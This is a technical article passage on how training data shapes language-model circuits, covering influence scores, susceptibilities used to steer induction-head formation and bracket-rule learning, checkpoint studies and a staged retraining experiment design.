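Chen and colleagues also calculated scores for induction heads in OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. This took 384 GPU-hours for the larger model, a small fraction of the compute used to train it. The top samples included a list of episode titles that differ only in their number and a table of months with a figure for each. These samples seem more abstract than those from the small Pythia models because they repeat a template more than an exact string.

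Nobody retrained these models without the samples, so the scores remain untested predictions. The result is easy to accept without a test because anyone who knows what an induction head does would expect repetitive text at the top of the list.

### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility measures how a component's role in the loss responds to a very small shift in the training data. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet use susceptibilities in reverse. They choose a change inside the network and calculate a change in the data that should produce it.

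To measure the susceptibility of an attention head, they hold the rest of a trained model fixed and let the head's weights wander at random near their trained values, with a preference for values that keep the loss low. Meanwhile, they record the model's overall loss and its loss on one particular token:

χ(head, token) = −Cov(overall loss, loss on the token − overall loss)

The covariance is large and positive if disturbing the head harms the prediction of this token much more than it harms the average prediction. This method does not require inverting a Hessian.

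Repeating the measurement gives a table χ with a row for every head and a column for every token or training sample. Let *h* be the list of weights that the samples have in training, and let μ be a list of measurements of the network's structure, one for each row. For small changes,

*d*μ = χ *dh*

and the smallest change in the data that produces a desired *d*μ is

*dh* = χ⁺ *d*μ

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. Suppose there is one head and two samples, with susceptibilities of 3 and 4, and the aim is to raise the head's measurement by 1. Raising the weight of the first sample by 1/3 would do it, and so would raising the weight of the second by 1/4. The pseudoinverse spreads the change over both:

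*dh* = (3, 4) / (3² + 4²) = (0.12, 0.16)

This gives 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1, as required. The overall size of the change is √(0.12² + 0.16²) = 0.2, which is smaller than the change needed if only one of the samples is altered.

### Turning an induction circuit up and down

Wang and Murfet tried this on a language model with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight heads each, so every token had 16 susceptibilities, one per head. The second-strongest pattern of variation in these values distinguished the induction circuit from the rest of the model and identified tokens that complete a repeated pair, such as the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat". The clearest examples were rare biological terms from their second appearance onwards.

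They then trained new models in which these tokens counted for more or less in the loss, with four models per setting.

| Weight of the selected tokens | Induction heads in the new models |
|---|---|
| 0 | almost none |
| 1 (ordinary training) | usually one, sometimes two |
| 2 | formed sooner, with higher scores |
| 4 | formed sooner, with higher scores, and often three of them |

The first row differs sharply from the results of Chen and colleagues, whose deletions only delayed the formation of the heads. This is probably because Wang and Murfet removed the whole regularity. They left the selected tokens in the text, but training no longer rewarded a model for predicting them, wherever they occurred. This change to *L* in *T*(*D*, *L*, *A*, *s*) tests fairly directly whether the heads form because they help predict repeated text.

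The result is weaker evidence that the susceptibilities themselves were useful. A simple rule that finds repeated pairs of tokens might have selected mostly the same tokens, and Wang and Murfet did not compare the two. None of the four settings removed the weight from an equal number of unrelated tokens, either. With a weight of 0, the model's responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets also changed somewhat.

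Collecting the estimates took about 500 times as much computation as training the model once, so for a model this small, retraining to measure the effect directly would take far less. Wang and Murfet expect the method to compare better with retraining for larger models, because the computation needed for training grows faster than the computation needed to measure one checkpoint.

### Choosing between two rules

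The second experiment used the bracket strings on which a model can learn either to count or to check nesting. Both rules reach perfect accuracy in training, so Wang and Murfet looked for a way to make one of them harder to learn. They measured how complex each solution is with the local learning coefficient, λ. It is low if the weights can vary a good deal before the loss rises, and high if they have little room to vary. In Bayesian learning theory, two solutions with the same loss compete according to

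log(odds of A over B) ≈ (λ_B − λ_A) × log *n*

where *n* is the number of training examples. With the 200,000 strings used here, a difference of 0.1 makes the simpler solution about 3.4 times as likely. Wang and Murfet treat it as a hypothesis that ordinary training follows this rule.

Favouring nesting means lowering λ for nesting and raising it for counting. Suppose two training strings have susceptibilities of 1 and 2 for nesting, and 2 and −1 for counting. To move each λ by 0.1 in the desired direction, the equation gives weight changes of +0.02 and −0.06. These are proportional to each string's counting susceptibility minus its nesting susceptibility, 2 − 1 = 1 and −1 − 2 = −3. Wang and Murfet used these differences as an approximation, which is exact up to a constant factor when the susceptibilities for the two rules are uncorrelated across strings and equally large overall.

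They measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 training strings in the three existing models that most clearly checked nesting and the three that most clearly counted. Strings that are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, like `(())))`, had high susceptibilities for nesting. Strings with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets that spend much of their length with more brackets closed than opened, like `))()`, had high susceptibilities for counting. Both rules reject both kinds of string, so the strings do not directly distinguish between the rules.

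Wang and Murfet replaced many ordinary invalid strings in the training data with such strings and trained 100 models on each dataset. A model scores 0 on the held-out strings if it counts and 1 if it checks nesting.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on held-out strings |
|---|---|
| original | 0.310 |
| more "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| more "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

With the "almost nested" strings, all 100 models learned to count. The "almost equal" strings moved the models towards nesting, as predicted, but Wang and Murfet admit that the reason was different. They had meant to make counting more complex but instead made nesting easier. When they measured λ on the new data, it had fallen for both rules, and by more for nesting.

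They suggest that the change was too large for a linear estimate, which is plausible. They removed 67,100 of the original 100,000 invalid strings and added 76,000 new ones. They also departed from the equation in choosing the strings. The most extreme examples on the counting side were valid strings with no pattern that anyone could describe, so they used the most extreme invalid ones instead.

Both predictions about direction were correct, but random guessing would get both right one time in four. The correct prediction of how λ would change for the "almost nested" strings is more impressive than the direction alone. For the "almost equal" strings, retraining produced the predicted outcome, but the measured λ refuted the explanation for it, which the accuracies alone would not have shown.

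### Following a circuit through saved checkpoints

An alternative that takes less compute is to study checkpoints from an existing training run. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, using 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models. They trained a version of a sparse autoencoder on the internal states from all checkpoints at once to follow the same unit through training. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, units that respond to the previous token appeared at about steps 1,000 to 5,000. Units that respond to repeated sequences appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

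We would expect this order if induction depends on information about previous tokens, but also if previous-token units were easier to learn and induction did not depend on them. Singh and colleagues had to supply parts of the circuit artificially to distinguish these possibilities.

The dates also depend on what researchers measure. Tigges and colleagues found induction heads in most of their Pythia models soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 1,000. The units in Ge and colleagues' study took at least ten times as long to appear. Both findings may be correct, since a head that attends to the right place differs from a unit that responds to repetition. Ge and colleagues had only 12 checkpoints after step 10,000, so they could date the later units only roughly.

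The order in which a model learns two skills does not reliably show that one builds on the other. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked how several families of models learned 91 small tasks. Some tasks combined others, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", which requires both the right ending and capital letters. Models learned the tasks in similar orders, with a mean rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models. But in 22 of 76 cases, a combined task reached the accuracy threshold before at least one of its components. The models also agreed substantially less on the order when the threshold was a share of each model's best score instead of a fixed accuracy.

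Checkpoints can still refute a causal claim. If a model fully has an ability before the circuit that supposedly produces it has formed, the claim is wrong, and the experimenter can skip retraining.

### Retraining only part of a run

An experimenter can also start from a checkpoint and train briefly on altered text. In the smallest Pythia model, the induction head forms over a span of 1,000 steps, which is 0.7% of the full run.

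The new model keeps whatever the old one had already learned. In that Pythia model, the previous-token head mostly forms before step 1,200, and the period that Chen and colleagues chose for the induction head starts at step 1,000. Changing the text from that point on can affect how the induction head forms, but it is too late to show which text the previous-token head depended on to form. The experimenter should therefore branch off before any part of the circuit has formed and check that *S* is still at its starting level. A second branch should continue on the original text as a control.

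Branches from one checkpoint share their initial weights and early training. Ten branches show how much the later part of training varies, but they do not replace ten runs with independent seeds. If the seed had already biased the model towards one rule before the checkpoint, all ten branches may follow that rule.

Fine-tuning a finished model raises the same problem most severely, because the circuit is already there. If the circuit survives training on text without repeats, there may have been no training pressure to change it. If it disappears, the new text may have trained the model to suppress it, as could have happened in the study that continued training GPT-2 on damaged parallel phrases. Fine-tuning therefore tests what preserves or removes a circuit rather than why it formed.

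### From a finished model to a retraining experiment

An experiment can use these methods in order of how much compute they need, starting with the least. Suppose ablation in an open model shows that a group of heads matters for choosing the right name, and removing random heads from the same layers does much less damage. A researcher proposes that these heads form because stories repeat names. The researcher first defines *S* so that it applies to any model, for instance as the highest score of any head of this kind, and lists other kinds of text that could cause the heads to form, such as page templates, indexes and contact lists.

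Influence scores from a small model can narrow that list. The researcher groups the highest-scoring samples by kind and keeps the two kinds with the most total influence. A third kind that scored low is worth adding because it could reveal that the estimate missed an important source.

The researcher then trains new models from scratch on the original text, on three versions that each lack one kind of regularity, and on a version with an equal amount of text removed at random. With five seeds each, this takes 25 runs, which cost about $2,700 for models with 300 million parameters at the price estimated earlier. The researcher should remove each regularity from the whole corpus, because deleting only the top samples may just delay the circuit. For the same reason, the runs should continue well past the point where the circuit normally forms.

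If the circuit disappears only from models trained without repeated names, the original explanation is probably right for this setup. If it survives every removal, any one of the three kinds may be enough to produce it, so the researcher should remove all three at once before ruling them out.
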